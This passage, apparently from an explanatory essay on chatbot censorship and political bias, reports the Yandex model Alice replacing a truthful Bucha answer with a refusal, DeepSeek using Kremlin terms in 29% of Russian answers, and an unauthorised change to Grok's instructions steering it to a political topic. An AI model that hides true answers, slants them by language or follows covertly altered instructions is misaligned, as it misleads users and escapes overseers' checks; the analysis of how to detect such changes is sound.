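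Samokhodskyi's strongest evidence of censorship came from asking Alice about the massacre in Bucha. Alice generated a truthful answer, then replaced it with a refusal before showing it to the user. This suggests that the model could answer correctly but a separate filter blocked the answer. Such a filter doesn't explain the pro-Kremlin answers in Russian, which might come from deliberate training or the text the model learned from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* suggests that the related model YandexGPT may reflect Russian texts more strongly because it supports only Russian and English, but also finds such causes hard to separate from outside.

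DeepSeek's results make the second explanation more plausible. Its answers were accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation", and a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to want that only in Russian.

In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Waight and colleagues note that the change had steered Grok towards a specific political topic. A chatbot receives such instructions as text along with the user's question, so changing them does not alter the model's weights. An investigator who compared the weights before and after the change would therefore have found no difference, and retraining would have been unnecessary.

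As with the hospital's altered file, only a record of who made the edit could show whether xAI had approved it, and outsiders had to rely on the company's statement.
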